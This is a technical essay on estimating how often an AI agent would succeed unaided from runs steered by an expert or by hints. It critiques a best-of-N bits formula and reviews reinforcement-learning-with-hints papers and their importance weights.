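Højmark and colleagues tested the formula on the same ten tasks as the milestone method, so they could compare its estimates with the share of correct final answers from unaided runs of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. They did three runs per task, with an expert choosing among 16 messages at every step. An initial write-up gives ten messages per step instead, with duplicates removed.

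| Task | Unaided success rate | Expert best-of-N estimate | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double then double: keep doubling a number | 96% | 0.4% | about 240 |
| Food sales: analyse a spreadsheet | 95% | 5.5% | 17 |
| Freon volume: calculate quantities of a gas | 91% | 0.2% | about 450 |
| Scavenger hunt: solve puzzles hidden in folders | 79% | 0.4% | about 200 |
| Collatz sequence: write and reuse a script | 76% | 13.8% | 6 |
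| Secret santa: deduce who gave no gift | 48% | 1.7% | 28 |
| Debugging program: repair a script and use its output | 40% | 5.0% | 8 |
| Fibonacci square: calculate with a Fibonacci number | 29% | 1.7% | 17 |
| Marathon pace: work out a running time to the Moon | 25% | below 0.05% | over 500 |
| Agent script: modify a program twice | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |

Every estimate was too low, and half of them were too low by a factor of more than 20. The estimates also ranked the tasks in the wrong order. The estimate for "agent script" was twice the estimate for "double then double", although the unaided agents completed "double then double" 32 times as often.

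Højmark and colleagues left out expert-steered runs that failed, because a probability of zero corresponds to infinitely many bits. Including those runs would probably have made the estimates even lower. If two of three runs fail, for example, leaving them out triples the average.

Three runs per task are too few to measure the size of the error precisely, but chance is very unlikely to explain why all ten estimates were too low. A bigger limitation is that none of the tasks was very hard for the agents. Even on "agent script", they succeeded in three of 100 unaided runs, while evaluators would use the method for tasks with no unaided successes. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on tasks where success is rarer or with models released after 2024.

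### Why the formula fails

In "double then double", the agent submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles it and submits the result, for eight submissions in total. If the expert accepts the agent's first message all eight times, the formula gives (1/2)^8, or 0.0039, which matches the reported estimate of 0.004. But nearly any message from the agent would have been fine at each step, so the correct weight is close to one.

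The formula at least halves the estimate for every message, however easy the step. Højmark and colleagues allowed up to 30 messages per run, so an agent that used all 30 could not get an estimate above one in a billion, even if it never needed any help.

Højmark and colleagues also argue that no other conversion from bits to probabilities would work. Each trivial step added to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug, adds a bit but barely changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same bit count as a hard one, so the same number of bits would have to convert to two very different success rates.

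The error isn't always in the same direction, however. Suppose a fraction a of the agent's messages would make progress and the list of 16 is in random order. On average, the formula then gives 0.5 × a if every message would make progress, 0.82 × a if one in ten would, and 0.94 × a if such messages are extremely rare. With a random order, the estimate is therefore always too low on average, and most of the error comes from easy steps, where many messages would make progress.

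Sorting the list by probability changes this. Each added token lowers a message's probability, so short messages tend to come first and long scripts last. Suppose the only useful message is a very short command that the agent writes once in 100 tries. It appears in about 15% of lists of 16, always at the top. The formula gives it a factor of 1/2, so the average over all lists is 0.074, more than seven times the true probability of 0.01. If the evaluator leaves out the runs where the command never appeared, the average is 0.5. The method therefore doesn't provide a dependable lower bound either.

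Using 1/i as the estimate instead, with messages in the order the agent wrote them, gives too high a value on average. If one message in 100 is useful, the first useful one is number 100 on average, but 1/i is sometimes large by luck and averages 0.047, nearly five times the true rate of 0.01. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) makes the same point about a method that draws tokens until one is valid. It says that the number of tries is an unbiased estimate of one divided by the probability, but that its reciprocal is a biased estimate of the probability.

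### The correct weight

The position of one useful message says little about how many of the others were useful too, and the correct weight depends on exactly that. Suppose a share a of the agent's possible messages are acceptable to the expert, and the expert picks at random among the acceptable ones on the list. The list contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − a)^N. Whenever it does, the chosen message has the same distribution as the agent's own acceptable messages. The choice therefore makes every acceptable message more likely by the same factor, and the weight for the step is

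w = a / (1 − (1 − a)^N)

| Share of acceptable messages | Chance that a list of 16 contains one | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.12 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.067 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.063 |

The evaluator can estimate the success rate without knowing a. The expert can count the acceptable messages on the list, m out of N, and choose one of them uniformly at random. The estimate from a successful run is the product of m/N over all its steps. A run that fails, or reaches a list with no acceptable message, counts as zero.

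To see that this is right on average, let f(x) be the chance of success after message x. Choosing at random gives an average chance of success equal to the sum of f over the m acceptable messages, divided by m. Multiplying by m/N replaces the m with N:

(m/N) × (1/m) × Σ f(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(x)

Each of the N messages is an ordinary sample from the unaided agent, so the average of the right-hand side is the probability that this agent writes an acceptable message and then succeeds. The same argument applies at every later step, so the product estimates the unaided agent's probability of succeeding using only acceptable steps.

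This estimate is a lower bound on μ, because agents can recover from bad steps. Suppose an agent types a wrong file name in a fifth of its messages and always corrects it afterwards. If the expert rejects those messages, the estimate for a ten-step task is 0.8^10, or 11%, even though the mistakes never make the agent fail. A more lenient expert brings the estimate closer to the true rate but helps the agent less. If the expert accepts every message, the method amounts to running the agent repeatedly without help.

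Counting avoids several problems with hints. It doesn't use token probabilities, so rounding errors and hidden reasoning don't affect it. The agent also never sees advice, so it can't mention the advice or change its style in response.

The counting method takes a lot of the expert's time. Suppose a task has 20 steps, half of the agent's messages at each step are acceptable, and every acceptable message leaves the agent equally well placed. The unaided agent would write acceptable messages at all 20 steps in about one run in a million. With 16 messages sampled per step, the counting method needs about 240 runs to reach a standard error of 10% of the true value, compared with about 100 million runs if the unaided agent is simply run repeatedly. But the expert has to judge 320 messages per run, or roughly 75,000 in total. With only three runs, the standard error would be about 90% of the true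 value.

### The Expert Completion Ratio

The initial write-up of the ten-task experiment used a similar method, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of ten messages make progress, and the evaluator multiplies the resulting fractions. But the expert then continues from the best message instead of a random acceptable one.

These estimates were much closer to the unaided success rates than the expert best-of-N estimates were. All ten were within a factor of four, and half were within a factor of about 1.35. For "double then double", the ratio gave 98.4%, against a measured 96%. The method can't give a higher value for eight steps, because it adds 0.02 successes and 0.02 failures to each count, so ten successes out of ten become 0.998.

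The method was less accurate on some other tasks. It estimated 24% for "freon volume", where the unaided rate was 91%, and 0.8% for "agent script", where the unaided rate was 3%. Its estimates were too low on eight tasks and slightly too high on two.

If the expert continues from the best message, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on average. Suppose all of the agent's first messages are acceptable, but 10% are excellent and lead to success 90% of the time, while the rest lead to success only 10% of the time. The unaided success rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A list of ten messages contains an excellent one 65% of the time, and the expert always continues from it. The estimate then averages 62%, because the first step gets a factor of one when every message is acceptable, even though the expert's choice made success more likely.

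The team recognised this problem and called it a crucial assumption that all the chosen messages lead to similar chances of later progress. It expected that judging the other messages by the best one would overstate their prospects. It also assumed that the rejected messages would never lead to success, which makes the estimate too low. These two errors partly cancel, so the good agreement on ten tasks could be a coincidence that does not carry over to harder ones. The team wanted to test the method on rarer successes, and advised against basing critical decisions on any of the methods except plain repetition.

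An expert can favour excellent messages without losing the guarantee, for instance by accepting only those. In the example, the estimate then averages 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, a valid lower bound on 18%.

It is better to give every message a score above zero and have a program draw one at random, with probability proportional to its score. The factor for the step is the average score on the list divided by the score of the chosen message. Suppose one message out of 16 has a score of 10 and the others have a score of 1. The program picks the high-scoring message 40% of the time, and the factor is then 0.16. If it picks any other message, the factor is 1.56. Every message can be drawn, so the estimate includes successes that begin with a poor step, and its average is exactly μ. Badly chosen scores only add noise, as in the sequential Monte Carlo method of Zhao and colleagues.

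### How far any choice can move a run

If an expert chose by instinct and kept no counts, the evaluator can still get a lower bound on the agent's unaided success rate. The expert can only pick from the N messages the agent proposed, and the probability that a particular message x is among them is at most N × p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the agent writes x in a single unaided attempt. No rule for choosing can therefore make x more than N times as likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a slightly sharper limit, 1 − (1 − p(x))^N, for a selector that always takes the highest-scoring answer.

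The weight for each choice is therefore at least 1/N, and after k choices it is at least 1/N^k. Since μ is the average of w × S,

μ ≥ r / N^k

If an expert twice chooses one of 16 messages and a quarter of the steered runs succeed, the unaided success rate is at least 0.25/256, or about 1 in 1,000. This bound holds even if the expert knows the solution or can see files that the agent can't. A step counts as a choice whenever the expert looks at the agent's message before deciding whether to ask for others, even if they accept it.

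The same inequality limits how much the expert can help. If the unaided agent succeeds once in a million runs, a single choice among 16 can raise the rate to at most 16 in a million. For half of the steered runs to succeed, the expert must make at least five such choices.

When the expert chooses at every step, the lower bound on the unaided success rate is valid but extremely loose. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a stronger language model in place of the expert and measured success with and without it on 89 terminal tasks. With eight candidates per turn, the success rate of the agent Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 55.2%. Its runs took about 34 turns, and for a run of that length the bound is 0.552/8^34, or about 10^−31. With four candidates per turn and runs of about 41 turns, the success rate of the larger agent K2-Horizon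 rose from 73.3% to 77.9%, and the bound is about 2 × 10^−25.

The weights of real successes must be far higher than this minimum. If the selector can still produce every kind of success, μ equals r times the average weight of a success. For Qwen3.6-35B, the average weight must therefore be 0.475/0.552, or 0.86. The selector made 34 choices per run, but most of them had little effect on the outcome.

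The selected runs also differed from unaided ones in ways that would make individual weights vary. Bhandari and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B took about half as many turns with eight candidates as without help. The selectors preferred messages that edited files, ran tests or combined several commands, and avoided ones that only read files. If many of the agent's unaided successes involve a lot of reading and slow progress, such successes will be rare among the selected runs and have large weights.

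Time limits are another source of error. All runs had an eight-hour limit, which included the selector's time. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share of runs that hit the limit rose from 2.0% to 4.4%. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent would do alone should stop the clock while the expert chooses.

### The effect of who chooses

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent with a 9-billion-parameter model completed 50.0% of runs on a set of terminal tasks without help. The rate rose to 68.0% when the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose among eight candidates at every step, but only to 51.0% when the agent's own model chose from the same kind of list. Comparing the candidates in pairs raised the rate to 54.8%, and training the small model to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons raised it to 57.1%.

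The unaided rate is 50% no matter who makes the choices, so a correct method should give 50% from each of these sets of runs. DeepMind's formula can't do this, because it counts at least one bit for each of the small model's choices, even though they are nearly useless. Human experts also differ in skill and in what they count as progress, so two experts could report very different numbers of bits for the same agent.

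With an automated selector, an evaluator could calculate the correct weight. Bhandari and colleagues define the assisted policy as the selector's probability of picking an action, averaged over all the lists the agent might have produced. Let s be the probability that the selector picks the message x when it appears at a random position among N − 1 fresh messages from the agent. There are N positions where x could appear, so q(x) = N × p(x) × s, and the weight is

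w = 1 / (N × s)

The weight is one if the selector picks at random (s = 1/N) and falls to its minimum of 1/N if the selector always picks x (s = 1).

If the evaluator repeatedly places x in a fresh list until the selector picks it, the number of tries is an unbiased estimate of 1/s, and dividing it by N gives an unbiased estimate of the weight. The selector must have no memory of the earlier lists, which is easy to arrange for a language model but hardly possible for a person.

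One estimate per turn would be too noisy for long runs. If the selector picks x one time in eight, the noise over 34 turns multiplies the average squared weight by about two billion. Averaging 100 estimates at each turn reduces that factor to 1.3, but takes about 800 selector calls per turn, or 27,000 per run. Choosing at only three turns would reduce this to about 2,400 calls per run. Bhandari and colleagues also suggest selecting at only a few turns, because their method used roughly four to nine times as many tokens as an ordinary run.

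### Human help with no limit on its content

Other evaluations let a human work with the agent more freely. In *AutoPenBench* (2024), a set of 33 hacking tasks, an agent completed 21% alone and 64% with human assistance. On the tasks based on real-world vulnerabilities, its success rate rose from 9% to 73%. Help tripled the success rate overall but raised it eightfold on these tasks, so an evaluator who measured this factor on easier tasks and applied it to harder ones could be badly wrong.

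Limiting the number of interventions doesn't by itself limit how much they can raise the success rate. *APT-Agent* (2026) compares autonomous hacking agents with PentestGPT, which needs a human to carry out its instructions. To keep the comparison fair, the human added no expert knowledge, and a run with more than three interventions counted as a failure. PentestGPT succeeded in 18.6% of runs under these rules. If each intervention had been a choice among 16 of the agent's own messages, three of them could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most 4,096. When the human writes freely, three messages can contain the whole solution, so the factor has no limit.

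## What reinforcement learning with hints shows

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks many times and making its better attempts more probable. Developers and evaluators have the same problem on very hard tasks, where every attempt may fail and leave them nothing to learn from. Several research groups therefore add hints during training. The finished model has to work without hints, so the hinted runs need to be reweighted to represent the unaided model, and the correct factor is again the importance weight w. Most of the groups' methods alter or omit w, and the models still improve, so good training results are not evidence that reweighting estimates μ accurately.

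### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times, often eight. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

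A group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − μ^G − (1 − μ)^G. In the three-decision example, this happens in 0.4% of groups of eight without the hint and 83% with it. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) reports that when a model learned to recommend products without hints, about 55% of groups on one dataset and 63% on another still gave no signal at the end of training.

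To raise μ, training follows its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases μ fastest. With hinted runs, the gradient is

gradient of μ = E_q[w × S × gradient of ln p(run)]

This is the same change of measure as before, and w is still the ratio for the whole run. Since w × S averages μ, the correct update shrinks as unaided success becomes rarer. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows something similar for its own method, where the extra gain from hinted runs on a task is proportional to μ. Other things being equal, that gain is a thousand times smaller when μ is one in a million than when it is one in a thousand.

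This makes the correct weight unattractive for training, where the developer wants the model to learn quickly from a rare success rather than to measure how rare it was, as an evaluator would.

### One ratio per token

Nath and colleagues give a hint only when all the unaided attempts at a problem fail. They then use a separate ratio for each token:

ratio = p(x_t | h_t) / q(x_t | h_t)

The denominator comes from the version of the model that produced the run, with the hint in its context, and the numerator from the version now in training, without the hint. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 94,000 mathematics problems, with hints from GPT-4o that suggested an approach without revealing the solution. In experiments with 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the method improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks by up to 4% over ordinary GRPO.

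*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ratio to an agent with tools. The agent is an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can write Python code to crop, mark or measure them. When eight attempts at a question fail, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves it and turns its solution into a hint that leaves out the final answer. The model then makes eight more attempts with the hint. The update covers only the model's own tokens, not the tools' replies.

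GRPO also clips the ratios so that no single token changes the model too much. Beacon's limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Here is how clipping would change the weight of a successful run with three tokens.

| Token | Unaided probability | Probability with the hint | Exact ratio | Clipped to 0.8–1.2 | Beacon's rule for a positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.025 |
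| Second | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | | | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Clipping every ratio makes the weight more than six times too large. Beacon's rule multiplies the advantage by the exact ratio and by the clipped ratio, then uses the smaller result. For a positive advantage, this caps high ratios but leaves low ones unchanged, so the product of the ratios is a fifth of the true weight. In a long run, thousands of tokens could add such errors. A cap also removes the largest weights, which in the tool example belonged to the runs done by hand that made up most of μ.

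Each ratio affects only the update for its own token, so training never computes these products. In the example, the first token gets 2.5% of a full update, the second gets none because its ratio is above the cap, and the third gets a full update. The model therefore learns least about the two tokens whose probabilities the hint changed. This may be one reason Nath and colleagues adjust their ratios further.

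Developers can tolerate such errors because the model attempts the tasks again after each update, and the rewards show whether it has improved. An evaluator who has never seen an unaided success has no comparable check on an estimate of μ. Developers also use the ratios one at a time, which makes small rounding errors nearly harmless.

### Openings with a sampling probability of one

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ADHint*, use a different kind of hint: the opening of a stronger model's solution, which the model has to continue. They set the sampling probability of every token in the opening to one, as in the earlier calculation for forced openings, so the ratio for each of these tokens is the probability that the model would write it.

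In the main experiments, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer questions about images. The stronger models' solutions averaged 3,100 tokens, and the openings covered up to roughly 20% of a solution, or about 620 tokens. If the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.8, each ratio is large enough for a useful update, but the product of all the ratios is only about 10^−60.

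Zhang and colleagues also show that r and μ can move in opposite directions. In a variant that computed the advantages for hinted and unhinted attempts together, the average reward rose steadily on hinted attempts but collapsed on unhinted ones. The model had become better at completing other models' solutions and worse at solving problems by itself. Their full method adjusts the advantages for the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of attempt. It also reduces the updates for tokens in the opening if the model's uncertainty there differs greatly from its uncertainty in the rest of the solution.

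### Hint reliance

The training method closest to an evaluator's needs comes from Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*. They train a second model to write hints, using the failed attempts and a reference solution, and reward it for hints whose successes would also be plausible without the hint. They define the hint reliance of a run as

reliance = ln q(run) − ln p(run) = −ln w

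If the average reliance over successful hinted runs is R, they prove that

μ ≥ r × exp(−R)

This holds because μ is r times the average weight of a success, and exp(−R) is the geometric mean of those weights. A geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average. In the three-decision example, every success has a reliance of 5.99 nats, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0005, which equals μ. For the expert who prefers the tool, R is about 9.1 nats and the bound is 0.00011, roughly a ninth of μ.

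An evaluator can calculate this bound from any batch of hinted runs. It is never higher than the ordinary weighted estimate from the same batch, so dividing it by 20 still gives a valid lower limit with 95% confidence. A single very large weight also affects it less, because it averages logarithms.

Reliance can be low even if the hint stops the agent from using some of its routes to success. The proof splits R into ln(r/μ) and the KL divergence of the hinted successes from the unaided ones, which is the reverse of the divergence that determines how many runs reweighting needs. If a hint removes routes that account for 90% of the agent's unaided successes but keeps the rest in the same proportions, R rises by only 2.3 nats. Reliance can therefore help show that an agent can succeed alone, but not that it can't.

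In training, Xia and colleagues divide each run's reliance by its number of tokens, so that long runs don't count as more reliant just because they are long. They then multiply the hint writer's reward by exp(−reliance per token / 0.3). At 0.01 nats per token, this factor is 0.97, close to its maximum of 1. But a 5,000-token run at that rate has a total reliance of 50 nats and a weight of about 2 × 10^−22. The hint writer could thus earn nearly the full reward for a hint that is useless for estimating μ.

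A related measure, the "affinity" score in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation. The score multiplies the share of updates whose token log-ratios stay within a limit by a factor that falls as those log-ratios become more spread out. The paper uses it to reduce updates that might destabilise training. A run of 10,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 0.99, gets a perfect score if the limit allows that ratio, but the product of its ratios is about 2 × 10^−44.

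### Training without the weight

Xia and colleagues use reliance only to train the hint writer. They keep the hint in context when they update the model that solves the problems, and *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same. The model then learns to solve the problem with the hint, and both methods depend on the improvement carrying over when the hint is removed.

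Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO), remove the hint but also use no ratio. They reveal more of a reference solution each time the model fails a problem and less each time it succeeds. They use the statistical term "proposal distribution" for the guided attempts, but accept a guided answer only if it earns a higher reward than all the unguided ones. They then train the model to give accepted answers to the original questions, weighting them all equally, however unlikely they were without the hint. This resembles the cross-entropy method without weights.

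One simulation used problems that each required four difficult decisions, and the reference solutions were wrong about some of them. Ordinary GRPO solved none of the hard test problems, while RGPO solved 99.5% of them after accepting an average of only 7.4 guided answers per repetition of the experiment. When the model always saw the full solution during training, its accuracy without hints was 1%, no better than chance.

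A handful of verified successes can thus be enough for training, even though an evaluator can learn almost nothing from them about how rare success was beforehand. Phan and colleagues analyze a simplified model with two possible answers. If the initial success rate is p₀, the expected training time grows at most in proportion to ln(1/p₀) with their method and at least in proportion to 1/p₀ with plain GRPO. Lowering p₀ from one in a thousand to one in a million would double ln(1/p₀) and multiply 1/p₀ by a thousand. If a hinted model learns a task quickly, an evaluator therefore can't tell which of the two rates it started with. Its success rate after training doesn't help either, because training has changed the model.

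### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. The table gives the closest tests of how these methods handle hinted runs. The scores are averages over different benchmarks, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Model | Part removed | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beacon* | Qwen3-VL-8B | All hints | 57.8 | 59.0 |
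| *ADHint* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reduced updates for some tokens in the opening | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| *Learning to Hint* | Llama-3.2-3B | Penalty for reliance | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| *Learning to Hint* | Qwen2.5-7B | Penalty for reliance | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| *Don't Tell the Answer* | Qwen2.5-7B | Weighting by affinity | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* | Small simulation | Acceptance by reward | About 13 | 99.5 |

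The tests by Xia and colleagues are the most relevant to evaluators because they isolate the effect of the reliance penalty, which modestly benefited both models. Average reliance climbed steadily during training without the penalty but stayed low with it. This suggests that a hint writer that only has to produce a mix of successes and failures drifts toward hints that give away more of the solution.

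None of these comparisons replaces the token ratios with exact whole-run weights or checks a weighted estimate against a measured success rate. Xia and colleagues plot average reliance, which doesn't show how much the weights vary from run to run.

### General strategies and worked steps

These experiments do help with choosing hints. With the reliance penalty, the hint writer produced shorter hints that contained fewer mathematical expressions and usually suggested a strategy. Without it, the hints tended to set up the calculation. In one problem, the task was to find the curve traced by the intersection of two moving lines. The writer with the penalty used 18 words to suggest expressing the intersection with a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. The writer without the penalty used 108 words to define coordinates and say which equations to write down.

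A general hint leaves the model to produce the intermediate steps itself, so they are more likely to resemble what it would write alone. A worked step can lead the model to skip its usual search or copy notation it would rarely choose. Wang, Han and colleagues found a similar difference in training results. On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.1% after training with abstract hints, compared with 39.9% for a method that gave it parts of expert solutions. These scores measure performance after training, though, and do not measure w.

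In the example, the general hint led to success in one of eight attempts and the detailed hint in three of eight. If successes with either hint had the same distribution as the model's unaided successes, an evaluator would need about 700 runs with the general hint for 10% error and about 170 with the detailed one. The general hint becomes the better choice if a mismatch between these distributions makes 1 + χ² more than three times as large for the detailed hint as for the general one. An extra divergence of 1.1 nats is enough, and a hint can easily add that much over a long run.

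A short hint can still give too much away. For another problem, about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, the hint from the writer with the penalty named three lengths and put the result just above 25, when the correct answer is exactly 25. Such a leak may barely raise reliance per token, because it might affect only a few tokens near the end of the solution.

For an agent looking for a security flaw, a general hint might suggest checking how the login page handles expired sessions, while a worked step would give the exact command. An evaluator can try both in a small batch of runs and compare r × exp(−R), using each run's total reliance rather than its average per token. The agents in these experiments were small models that worked mostly on mathematics or images, so the advantage of general hints may not carry over to long tasks with many tools.
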